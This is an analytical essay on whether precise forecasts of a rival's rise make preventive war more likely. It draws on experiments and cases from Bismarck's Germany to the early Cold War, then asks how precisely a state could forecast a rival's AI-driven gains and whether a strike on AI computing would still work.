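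In *War and Peace* (2025), Jiang, Villeval and colleagues paired 296 students for a 21-period game in which one player's strength gradually rose from 0.2 to 0.8 while the other's fell from 0.8 to 0.2. In each period the players split a sum equally unless one of them challenged. A challenge destroyed a tenth of the sum, divided the rest according to strength and cost the challenger a further 1 per cent. The sum grew over time for some pairs, stayed constant for others and shrank for the rest.

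A player who cared only about money would challenge in the same periods however the sum was changing. But during the first eight periods, when a challenge was profitable, the declining player challenged 77.9 per cent of the time if the sum was shrinking, 67.8 per cent if it was constant and 55.0 per cent if it was growing. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people dislike starting a conflict and expect the other player to reward restraint later, when there will be more to share. All three groups knew how strength would change and had equally precise forecasts of it, so the differences came from what the players expected to gain from peace.

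A challenge in this game does not stop the other player's rise, so it is closer to seizing an advantage while it lasts than to a preventive strike. None of these experiments varied the precision of the forecast either. Researchers could easily do so in the second game, for instance by telling some pairs exactly when their strengths would cross and others only that they would cross at some point in the 21 periods. To test a strike at the end of a window, however, the game would also have to let a successful challenge stop the rise.

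## Forecasts of decline and decisions on war, 1914 to 1954

Players in a laboratory know how power will shift, but real leaders have to rely on worse forecasts and have far more to lose if they misjudge it. Germany in 1914, Britain and France in the mid-1930s, Japan in 1941 and the United States in the early Cold War all expected to lose ground to a rival, but only Germany and Japan chose war. If precise forecasts lead to strikes, those two should have had a more exact idea than the others of when they would lose ground.

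Germany had also faced this choice earlier, under Otto von Bismarck, and his reasons for refusing are the best-known case against preventive war.

### Bismarck's objection

France lost a war to Prussia and its German allies in 1871, then recovered quickly. By 1875 the German general staff estimated that a reorganization would add 144,000 soldiers to the French army and give it 19 corps to Germany's 18 (Silverstone 2016, *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox*). Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of staff, concluded that France would be ready for a war of revenge by 1877, and that fighting it then would kill 100,000 more Germans than fighting soon. He pressed for war. Bismarck shared some of the alarm and stopped the export of 10,000 saddle horses to France because he took the attempted purchase as preparation for war, but he refused to attack.

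In 1887 the generals again pushed for war, this time against Russia. New rifles and artillery would bring the German army to its peak relative to its rivals in 1888, and a foreign ministry official noted that the generals expected 1889 to be a particularly bad year. Moltke and his deputy, Alfred von Waldersee, called for an attack that winter. Bismarck refused again. He said Germany would not help Austria if Austria attacked Russia on its own initiative.

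Writers often quote Bismarck against preventive war. In his memoirs he wrote that a statesman can't see the cards of Providence clearly enough to run ahead of history on his own calculations. The historian A. J. P. Taylor went further and praised Bismarck for ignoring "a speculative future". Trachtenberg (1999) quotes this in *Making Grand Strategy* but finds it hard to take seriously, because any sensible policy depends on some idea of where events are heading. That is a fair reply to Taylor, but Bismarck's principle only rules out starting a war on the strength of a forecast. It still allows a state to arm or find allies because of one.

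He was right, at least for a long time. France did not attack in 1877 and Russia did not attack in 1889. The generals may well have been right about how strong both armies would be, but they assumed without much evidence that countries able to fight would do so. Germany did eventually fight France and Russia together, in what a defender of Moltke could call worse conditions. But that war came 39 years after 1875, so it is poor support for a forecast of a French attack in 1877.

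Silverstone's account also makes it doubtful that uncertainty was Bismarck's main reason for opposing preventive war. He agreed that Germany's relative power was slipping, he feared French and Russian intentions, and he didn't question the generals' view that Germany would win. He objected to what would follow the victory. In 1875 talk of war had led the British prime minister to explore an alliance with Russia to contain Germany, and Bismarck concluded that an attack would turn all of Europe against the new empire. In 1888 he warned the future Kaiser William II that even a successful war with Russia would leave Germany between two defeated states, both with great military potential.

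This second objection does not depend on the forecast. In the earlier example, if victory creates enemies who inflict a further loss of 70 on the attacker on average, the loss from a strike rises from 40 to 110, which is more than the 100 lost by letting the rival rise. The state should then not strike, even if it is certain the rival will rise and knows the exact date.

### Germany in 1914

In 1914 the German general staff had a new date for Russia's rise, around 1917, when Russia was due to finish a large army programme. French loans were also paying for railways that would carry Russian troops west faster. Good Authority's *Five lessons for China about 'peaceful rise' from 1914* (2014), an article by the political scientist Jack Snyder, puts the expected increase in Russian military power at 40 per cent over three years.

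Germany's war plan made the date more important. The Schlieffen Plan required the army to defeat France quickly, while Russia was still assembling its forces, and then turn east. Faster Russian mobilization would leave less time to defeat France. According to Levy, German military leaders were confident of beating Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might be unable to win a war against Russia and France together. They therefore had a specific threshold in mind, and Russia was due to reach it on a published schedule.

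The chief of staff was by now Moltke's nephew, also called Helmuth von Moltke. In the spring of 1914 he told Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, that Russia would finish arming in two or three years. He said that Germany's enemies would then be too strong, and that the only course was a preventive war while Germany still had a reasonable chance. This comes from an account Jagow wrote later, but he also repeated the forecast on 18 July 1914 in a letter to the German ambassador in London. He wrote that in a few years Russia would be ready to fight, would have its Baltic fleet and strategic railways, and would crush Germany with the number of its soldiers. He added that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany must not shrink from a fight if one came.

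Germany then backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia, knowing this could bring in Russia. Levy notes that German leaders wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilize first, so Russia would take the blame.

This looks like strong support for the hypothesis, because a fairly exact and alarming forecast preceded a war, but the timing fits less well. If the window really closed in 1917, Germany should have waited until about 1916 under the rule for a known deadline, yet it went to war almost as soon as the forecast took shape. One explanation is that the window was closing gradually, so each year of waiting made the war harder. Another is that the assassination of the Austrian heir, Franz Ferdinand, offered an unusually good opportunity, because Austria-Hungary had its own reason to fight and was certain to take part. Germany couldn't count on that in a later crisis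 over something else.

A third explanation is less favorable to the hypothesis. In December 1912, before Russia had adopted the programme that was due to end in 1917, Moltke told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came the better. The 1917 date may therefore have given Moltke a better argument for a war he already wanted.

German leaders also misjudged how a war would go, which made the Russian programme look more dangerous. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, shows that soldiers across Europe believed that attackers had the advantage, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways increasingly favored defenders. When attacking is easy, a small change in the balance of forces produces a large change in what each side can conquer. Suppose two armies start out equal and one grows by 40 per cent, so that it has a 1.4 to 1 advantage. The smaller army is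 still safe if an attacker needs 3 to 1 to succeed, but it is in serious danger if an attacker needs only 1.2 to 1. Germany could therefore estimate Russian numbers accurately and still overestimate the danger.

Van Evera's best example is a calculation by the French general Ferdinand Foch. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires one shot a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. With guns that fire ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000, so Foch concluded that better guns help the attacker. The arithmetic is exact, but Foch left out that the defenders are in trenches while the attackers are crossing open ground.

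Germany's political forecasts were no better. In February 1914 Jagow expected Britain to stay neutral in a European war, partly because he thought the German fleet would frighten it. The same officials dated the Russian programme to within a year but were wrong about who their enemies would be.

### Whether every power favored 1914

*Better Now Than Later* (Snyder 2014) treats it as a puzzle that all the great powers of continental Europe saw 1914 as a favorable moment for war. In the two-period model, this can't happen if both sides judge the balance correctly, because whatever one side loses by waiting the other gains. If Germany's position was getting worse, Russia's was getting better, and Russia should have wanted to wait. Snyder therefore uses the case to show the limits of bargaining models of war.

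His explanation in the Good Authority article is that the powers armed in bursts, so each went through short periods of rise and decline and could find reasons to prefer one year to another. He also points to alliances. Russia and France were militarily ready in 1914 and firmly committed to each other, and each worried that it might face Germany alone in a later crisis. They also feared that if they gave way, Austria and Germany would disarm Serbia, win over other Balkan states and gain control of Russia's trade route through the Turkish Straits.

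Some German diplomats expected Russia to back down in 1914 because it would be much stronger in three years. They reasoned soundly from the forecast, but Russia did not back down, even though it knew more about its own army programme than anyone in Berlin did.

Levy disputed the paradox in *Everyone's Favorite Year for War—or Not?*, an exchange with Snyder (Snyder and Levy 2015). He had earlier asked why Russian leaders confronted Germany instead of buying time until their forces were ready. He suggested that one side may have misjudged the balance, that the two sides may have looked at different kinds of military strength, or that domestic politics may have dominated their decisions.

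Part of the disagreement may come from comparing different things. A Russian minister could think that 1917 would be a much better year for war than 1914, and still prefer fighting alongside France in 1914 to giving way and perhaps fighting later without French support. On this reading, Russia's choice depended on what it expected France to do, and a better estimate of its own future strength would have changed little.

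The bargaining models also assume that the two sides look hard for a deal before they fight. But according to an H-Diplo/ISSF discussion of Trachtenberg's work on the July 1914 crisis, the continental powers gave very little thought to the terms of a settlement. Because nobody found out which bargains were available, it is hard to say whether a commitment problem made a bargain impossible.

### Britain and France in the mid-1930s

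In the 1930s Germany made little effort to hide its rise. It announced conscription and an air force in March 1935, and in March 1936 it sent troops into the Rhineland, which the treaties of Versailles and Locarno required it to leave demilitarized. Britain and France could see the power shift, but neither struck. According to Levy, France most feared the growing German army, and Britain most feared the air force. No German programme had a completion date comparable to 1917, when Russia's was due to finish.

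Many people have since concluded that British leaders should have gone to war with Germany sooner. The American Conservative, reviewing a later book by Silverstone, calls this the conventional wisdom, which American advocates of military action still cite. That conclusion depends on knowing what Germany did next. Historians disagree about how much British leaders knew at the time, and a common view is that they failed to grasp Hitler's aims and overestimated the threat from his bombers.

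Silverstone's explanation for the decision in 1936 is close to Bismarck's reasoning. As Levy summarizes it, British and French leaders feared that even a successful war would divide their own publics and leave an unstable political order that few people saw as legitimate. Marching into Germany would have stopped the rearmament for a while, but it would also have confirmed the German resentment of the Versailles treaty that Hitler had used to build much of his support. If these fears were the main reason for the decision, a more precise forecast of German strength would have made little difference.

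Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, give the forecast a much larger role. In their account, British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent an eventual war. These leaders believed that the balance had shifted in Germany's favor by 1936, but that British rearmament would reverse this by the end of the decade. They made concessions to delay the war until Britain was ready. Levy says the critical factor was the expectation that Germany's advantage would be temporary.

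A state that expects its decline to be temporary has a reason to delay war, which reverses the usual logic of preventive war. A more precise forecast strengthens that reason. For example, if British planners had put their chance of winning at 40 per cent in 1936 and 60 per cent in 1939, they would have wanted to wait, and the more certain they were of those figures, the more they would have wanted to. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning holds for any similar ones.

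The two explanations are compatible, since a leader could expect both a worse peace after a war in 1936 and better odds in 1939. But Ripsman and Levy's explanation is hard to prove. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, spoke in 1938 as though the Munich agreement might bring lasting peace, but a leader who was only buying time would have wanted to sound the same way. The forecast was partly right. By 1940 Britain had enough fighters to hold off the German air force, but France, which had the large army, collapsed in six weeks.

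### Japan in 1941

Japan had the most detailed forecast of these states, and it concerned Japan's own supplies more than its rival's growth. Japan was at war in China and bought most of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, which in effect stopped oil sales to Japan.

The navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor at the end of July that the stocks would last two years, or eighteen months if Japan went to war. On 6 September Teiichi Suzuki, the head of the government's planning board, told a conference of leaders before the emperor that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict controls on civilian use. The two estimates came less than six weeks apart and differed by about a year, so the date was less exact than either man made it sound.

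Either way, Japan had to strike well before its oil ran out, because its fleet needed fuel to fight. On Nagano's figures, a year of waiting would have used half the stock, and the other half would have lasted nine months in a war. Each month of delay therefore used up enough fuel for about three weeks of fighting.

The naval balance was also getting worse for Japan. Japanese planners put their fleet at about 70 per cent of the American one in late 1941. Because of the huge American building programme, they expected this to fall to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. The weather imposed an earlier deadline, since winter storms would soon make landings in Southeast Asia more difficult. In early November the leaders agreed to let negotiations run until the end of the month, and to attack in early December if they failed.

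Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is the closest match to the claim that a state with a precise forecast will strike near the end of its window. Japan tried diplomacy for as long as its planners thought safe, then attacked within days of the deadline. But the attack was hardly a preventive strike in the sense of stopping a rival's rise, since Japan had no means of reaching American shipyards. It hoped to cripple the Pacific fleet for long enough to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies and build a defensive line that the United States would not think worth breaking.

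Levy notes that weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger rivals whose lead is growing, and treats Japan as an important exception. He connects this exception with evidence that people take greater risks when every option looks like a loss. Ambiguity aversion would suggest that a vague forecast of the war should have restrained Japan's leaders, and this risk-taking would also explain why it did not. Nagano told his colleagues that he had some confidence about the first two years of a war but could not predict what would happen after that. Japan's leaders chose to fight even though their forecast of the war was poor and their forecast of what would happen if they waited was clear.

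Their figures for the war were precise. In November Suzuki forecast that if Japan captured the East Indies, it would have 2.55 million kilolitres of oil to spare after one year of war, 0.15 million after two and 0.70 million after three. The second-year surplus would cover only about eleven days of wartime use. The forecast also depended on shipping the captured oil to Japan. By the third year American submarines were sinking so many tankers that Japan received only a fraction of the oil Suzuki had promised.

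Dale Copeland, in a commentary published alongside Levy's, argues that Japan's leaders went to war because they expected economic and military decline. The restrictive trade policies of the Depression had threatened to cut Japan off from resources it badly needed. In his account, the leaders saw war as the lesser of two evils and thought it better to fight now than later. The oil figures support him, though they don't show that decline alone was enough to cause the war. The United States also wanted Japan to leave China, and a Japanese government willing to withdraw could probably have regained its oil supply, but the army considered withdrawal unacceptable whatever the fuel situation.

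The case also shows how a hedge can create the deadline it was meant to avoid. American officials wanted the embargo to restrain Japan without a war. Before July, Japanese planners could foresee a gradual decline, but the embargo let them estimate the month when their oil would run out by dividing the stock by daily consumption.

### The United States and the Soviet bomb

Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons. American officials and scientists expected this monopoly to end but disagreed about when. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years, while several of the scientists thought four or five. In July 1949 American intelligence agencies gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. The Council on Foreign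 Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* notes that this was far sooner than Washington had thought possible. Three weeks after the test, before analysts had confirmed it, a CIA memorandum still gave the same dates as the July estimate.

The agencies gave a range three years wide, but the true date came almost a year before the range began. A government that used the forecast to strike at the last safe moment would have been too late, even if it had distrusted the most probable date and planned to attack just before the earliest possible one.

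But the United States probably did not lose a good opportunity by this, because its monopoly on the bomb gave it no quick way to win a war. Some air force officers did think about hitting first. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, quotes one general's advice: "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit." The reasoning was that no defense could stop every bomber, so it was best to destroy them on the ground, which is closer to pre-emption than to prevention. In May 1949, however, a committee of senior officers reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could still have advanced into Western Europe.

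After the test, the forecast changed from when the Soviet Union would have a bomb to when it would have enough bombs. In January 1950 President Truman ordered a review of American strategy in light of Soviet nuclear weapons. Paul Nitze of the State Department was the main drafter of the resulting report, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950). *NSC 68* estimated that by mid-1954 the Soviet Union would have about 200 bombs and could do serious damage to the United States in a surprise attack. Officials came to call 1954 the "year of maximum danger".

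The United States had an official and alarming forecast dated four years ahead, much like Germany's in 1914. NSC 68 nevertheless rejected preventive war. It argued that most Americans would find an unprovoked attack unacceptable, and that the attack would probably fail to make the Soviet Union surrender or keep it from overrunning much of Europe and Asia. It used the date to call for a very large military build-up. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Stuart Symington, the secretary of the air force, had likewise responded to the Soviet test by asking for faster rearmament, warning that disaster could be imminent if the balance shifted.

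Trachtenberg cautions against calling this a defensive policy. NSC 68 aimed to make Soviet power retreat, through a military advantage so large that the United States could force concessions without fighting. Nitze wrote that the strategy would increase the risk of general war. But the build-up took two years to change the balance, and by then the Truman administration was about to leave office and could not use the strength it had built.

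In June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them, while Soviet bombers could reach America only on one-way missions. Under a simple model of a closing window, the United States should have struck then or not at all. But American leaders compared their position with the one they expected after rearming and concluded, as British leaders had in 1936, that they would be stronger if they waited. A state can be losing its lead in one kind of weapon and still expect its overall position to improve for a few years.

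The idea of preventive war persisted. Trachtenberg thinks the impulse was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars believe, according to H-Diplo/ISSF's introduction to another set of reviews. His longer study of these years, "A Wasting Asset", takes its title from the idea that American nuclear superiority was losing its value. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned the speech. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that an endless arms race might force the country to consider whether its duty to future generations was to start a war at the best moment it could choose.

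Eisenhower decided against preventive war. The basic security policy his administration adopted in October 1953 omitted earlier language about eliminating the Soviet threat. By the end of 1954, Trachtenberg writes, American strategy was essentially defensive, and a formal policy paper that December ruled out preventive war. One reason was the hydrogen bomb, which both sides had begun to test and which made any general war far more destructive. Another was a doubt Bismarck had shared about what victory would achieve. In June 1954 Eisenhower asked a group of senior officers what they would do with a victory that left the region from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government.

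Eisenhower also distrusted the predicted date. *A New Look at the New Look*, in the Claremont Review of Books, describes how he opposed speeding up military preparations to meet supposed years of maximum danger. He wanted a level of defense the country could afford for decades. A specific date encourages a state to focus on a single moment, and once Eisenhower stopped believing in that date, he had little reason to prefer a war before it to one after it.

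The Soviet Union did not attack in 1954. Later estimates put its arsenal at about 150 bombs that year, so NSC 68's figure was reasonably good. Like the elder Moltke's forecast for 1877, NSC 68 was much more accurate about the rival's capabilities than about its actions.

Washington's restraint also fits poorly with another theory of preventive war. Levy reports Copeland's argument that a declining state is more likely to strike when there are two dominant powers, because it has less to fear from third states if the war weakens it. In the only one of these cases with two dominant powers, the United States held back even though it had a nuclear advantage and a forecast of when it would lose it. Levy also quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought Americans would support really bold action only in great anger or great fright, and that a sudden rise in an enemy's capability would not frighten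 them enough.

### What the cases can prove

| Declining state | What it expected | How exact the date was | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1875 and 1887–88 | French recovery, then Russian rearmament | A particular year, 1877 or 1889 | Kept the peace |
| Germany, 1914 | Russian army and railways complete | Within two or three years | Accepted war at once |
| Britain and France, 1935–36 | German army and air force growing; Britain expected to recover | No fixed date | Made concessions and rearmed |
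| Japan, 1941 | Oil running out, American fleet growing | Mid-1942 to mid-1943 for the oil | Attacked within months |
| United States, 1945–49 | First Soviet bomb | Mid-1950 to mid-1953 by the last estimate; wrong | Kept the peace |
| United States, 1950–54 | About 200 Soviet bombs | Mid-1954 | Rearmed, then settled for defense |

Some precise forecasts were followed by war and others by restraint. The elder Moltke's forecast was at least as exact as his nephew's, and the 1954 date was about as exact as the 1917 one. So an exact date was not enough to produce a strike. It may still have made war more likely, and these cases can't rule that out, because nobody knows what the younger Moltke would have advised if he had expected Russia to overtake Germany at some unknown point in the next twenty years.

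Britain and France, whose forecasts had the vaguest dates, held back, as the hypothesis predicts. But they had other reasons to wait, and the most precise part of Britain's forecast was probably that its own position would improve. Japan is better evidence because its leaders worked from dated figures and planned both their diplomacy and their attack around them. Even in Japan's case, the date was very close, which may have mattered more than its precision.

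These are also some of the most famous decisions in modern history, and scholars did not choose them at random. Scholars have argued over rival theories of power shifts mainly by studying World War I, as Lee observes in a study of the Schlieffen Plan, and each side says its theory explains the war. A case that fits so many theories does little to decide between them. Cases in which a state foresaw a rival's rise and did nothing get less attention. Levy mentions one, Britain's acceptance of American growth at the end of the nineteenth century, and there must be many in which leaders hardly discussed acting.

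The documents are also hard to trust, because leaders who want a war have good reason to cite a deadline and those who don't will stress uncertainty. Moltke wanted war in 1912, and by 1914 he could cite a more precise deadline for it. Jagow recorded their conversation after the war began, when he had his own reputation to protect. If the wish for war came before the forecast, even a strong correlation between exact dates and strikes would be weak evidence of how forecasts affect decisions.

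A fairer test would be to collect every dated warning that a general staff or intelligence agency gave its government, including the forgotten ones, and count how often a strike followed. The German general staff gave such warnings in 1875, 1887 and 1914, and only the last ended in war. Three warnings are far too few to estimate a rate, but they allow a comparison within one country. Each time, the general staff named a date within a few years and recommended fighting before it. The chancellor who received the first two warnings thought that victory would leave Germany less secure, while the government that received the third was already prepared to risk a European war for its ally.

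## How precisely a rise in power from AI can be forecast

In 1914 German officers could estimate when Russia would grow stronger from an army programme with an end year and railways already under construction. Advanced AI has no such timetable, so a state that fears a rival's AI has to judge when the capabilities will arrive, how far ahead the rival is, how much power the rival will gain, and how late a strike could still prevent that gain. In late 2026, outsiders can measure the rival's present position fairly well but know very little about how late a strike would still work.

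### When the capabilities will arrive

Most forecasts of recent AI progress have been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

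Todd expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. It reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. The experts in a larger survey were much further off. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

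Todd gives two reasons for the errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and since nobody knew whether this would last, many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old and new trends. Todd also misread test scores. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent takes about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20, so steady improvement looks slow at first and then sudden. Forecasters can correct both mistakes, and Todd's predictions from the end of 2025 onwards were more accurate.

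*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a smaller record, gives contrary evidence. It lists five prominent predictions whose outcome was clear by August 2026, and four of them had named too early a date. Five well-known predictions are hardly a fair sample. The two records also may not conflict, because Todd mostly scored forecasts of test results and revenue, while three of the four failed predictions were about AI's use at work, such as the claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

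Experts still disagree by decades about when a capability as broad as AGI will arrive. In September 2025 the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025). In one chapter, Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. In another, Sarah Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, or between 2040 and 2055.

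Brundage and Kreps are partly forecasting different things. Brundage leaves out robotics and predicts what AI will be able to do, not how soon employers will use it. Kreps is forecasting a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields, and expects forerunners of it sooner. Progress since these forecasts has been closer to what Brundage described. But Brundage also thought AI would probably be superhuman in almost all of coding and mathematics by the end of 2025. The best FrontierMath score was still 40 per cent then, so the 2027 date may be somewhat early too.

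A state that had to choose today between striking and never striking would need to know whether Brundage or Kreps is right. With the earlier losses of 40 from a strike and 100 from an unstopped rise, and a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a strike is worthwhile only if the rise will come within about 19 years, or by about 2045. Brundage's date is well before 2045, but Kreps's range runs from five years before that year to ten years after it.

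### How far ahead the leader is

Outsiders can compare published models directly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago a closed model first matched the best open-weight ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, so any single figure depends partly on the date of measurement.

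Other measures give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average lag of about four months for open models behind closed ones on one index of capabilities. It also estimates a lag of 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete, with closed models handling tasks about 1.74 times as long. Both figures are for open models in general, not only Chinese ones, and neither they nor Raschka's figure can include models that companies keep private.

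The gap in computing power is much larger. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates the capacity of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye counted cooling units on satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, has about 14 times the central estimate.

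The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, but even 141,000 would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2, so Colossus 2 is clearly the bigger site despite the imprecise estimate. Cottier and Bye expect the Huawei site to remain far behind until at least 2028. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 4% of Nvidia's total computing power and think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

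National totals are harder to establish. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data-center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own building-by-building count is over 24 gigawatts for China and 56 for the United States. China therefore has more than two fifths of the American total, a much smaller gap than in the chip figures. However, much of that capacity serves ordinary computing, and Huawei's chips do less computation for the same power.

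China also rents computing abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, puts the rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of the Huawei site and not far below that of Colossus 2. The 2027 forecast depends on what the United States allows, so forecasting China's rise partly means forecasting American policy. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes American moves in November 2026 against smuggled chips, rented chips and the training of Chinese models on the outputs of American ones. In Parekh's account, the American lead, initially between three and six months, grows to nine months.

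The same lead in months is also a larger gap in capability if progress speeds up. If models improve twice as fast as before, a three-month lead covers as much progress as a six-month lead used to.

### From capability to power

Even if someone could forecast exactly what AI will be able to do, its military and economic effects would still be uncertain. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI), Delaney notes that spying on current developments is far easier than predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology.

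One reason is that organizations take time to adopt new tools. Todd and most other forecasters had expected no large effects on economic output and employment by October 2026, and none had appeared, even though the models themselves were ahead of the forecasts. A study reported in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) found that coding agents, AI systems that write software largely by themselves, produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code.

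Armed forces may be slower still. Suppose a state knows that a rival's AI will become able to plan military operations sometime in 2028, and that the rival's forces will then need two to ten years to make use of it. The power shift could come anytime from the start of 2030 to the end of 2038. Learning the exact day the AI will gain this ability would shorten that nine-year range by only a year.

The size of the effect is just as uncertain. In the two-period model, a state with a 90 per cent chance of winning a war fights if it expects that chance to fall below 60. If a known AI capability could lower it by anything from 5 to 50 points, the state can't tell whether it will fall that far. Fearon argues in his chapter of the RAND volume that AI probably won't let one nuclear power disarm another. The attacker would have to destroy almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons in an operation it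 could never test, while the defender could use decoys and keep its control systems off any network. Karl Mueller adds in another chapter that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so even an unfounded fear of such an attack could lead to a strike.

AI can also speed up the research that produces better AI, which makes past trends a poor guide. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to measure this effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, but other ways of analyzing the scores gave figures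 from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the main estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

A capability that was three years away at the old pace will arrive in 33 months if the pace rises by a factor of 1.1, in 19 months if it rises by 1.9 and in 12 months if it rises by 2.9. These figures assume that the pace then stays constant. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion about recursive self-improvement,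 in which AI systems help to build their successors, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

Google DeepMind, another leading developer, also credits AI with part of its recent progress. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). But a foreign analyst could learn little about timing from that remark, since "a major factor" could describe a small speed-up or a large one.

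Secrecy makes forecasting harder. Raschka points out that companies may reach a given score with private models well before they release one. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A rival government may know more than the public. Delaney doubts that American companies are secure enough to keep China from following their technical work. But stolen evidence might not make forecasts much more precise, because METR's staff and Anthropic's own researchers saw the unredacted material and remained quite uncertain how to interpret it.

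### How long a strike would still work

A raid on a nuclear programme can destroy equipment that takes years to replace, but a trained AI model is a set of files that anyone with a copy can run on other machines. Kreps notes that code can be copied or concealed. Brundage thinks the leading companies are far from ready to stop a capable state from stealing their models. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro are already public, so no strike could take them back.

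Computing hardware is a better target. Brundage expects computing power to be the main limit on states' ability to adapt and run stolen models. Delaney describes computing as very centralized now and relatively easy to sabotage, but thinks developers could respond by moving into hardened underground sites or training a model across many places at once.

China's computing is already fairly dispersed. Cottier and Bye estimate that by August 2026 the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia held only about 11 per cent of all the Ascend 910C chips the company had sold. The 910C was then Huawei's main AI chip. Everlyn and colleagues track more than 1,000 Chinese data centers and report that builders in China routinely finish a 100-megawatt site in under a year. Destroyed chips would probably take longer to replace than buildings, because export controls limit the supply. An attack on the computing that China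 rents abroad would hit a third country.

A strike that delayed the rival by only a year would fall far short of the ten and a half years needed in the earlier example. A short delay could matter more if both sides are competing for a lead. If Chinese developers are three months behind, setting American developers back six months would put China three months ahead, provided its own work continued at the same pace. Whether such a lead would be worth a war again depends on how quickly capability becomes power.

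The window for a preventive strike closes gradually, because each new copy of a model and each new site reduces what a strike can achieve. A strike that would delay the rival by three years in 2027 might delay it by one year in 2028 and by a few months in 2029. The state considering a strike would have to decide how long a delay must be to justify one.

### No agreed threshold

There may also be no event that marks the point when it is too late to strike. The first Soviet bomb test was a definite event, which American analysts could confirm within weeks. Delaney argues that superintelligence has no such point, because what counts is the gap between the two sides. Recursive self-improvement is not a clear threshold either, because it comes in degrees, and a leading state could add computing power in small steps without giving its rival an obvious moment to act.

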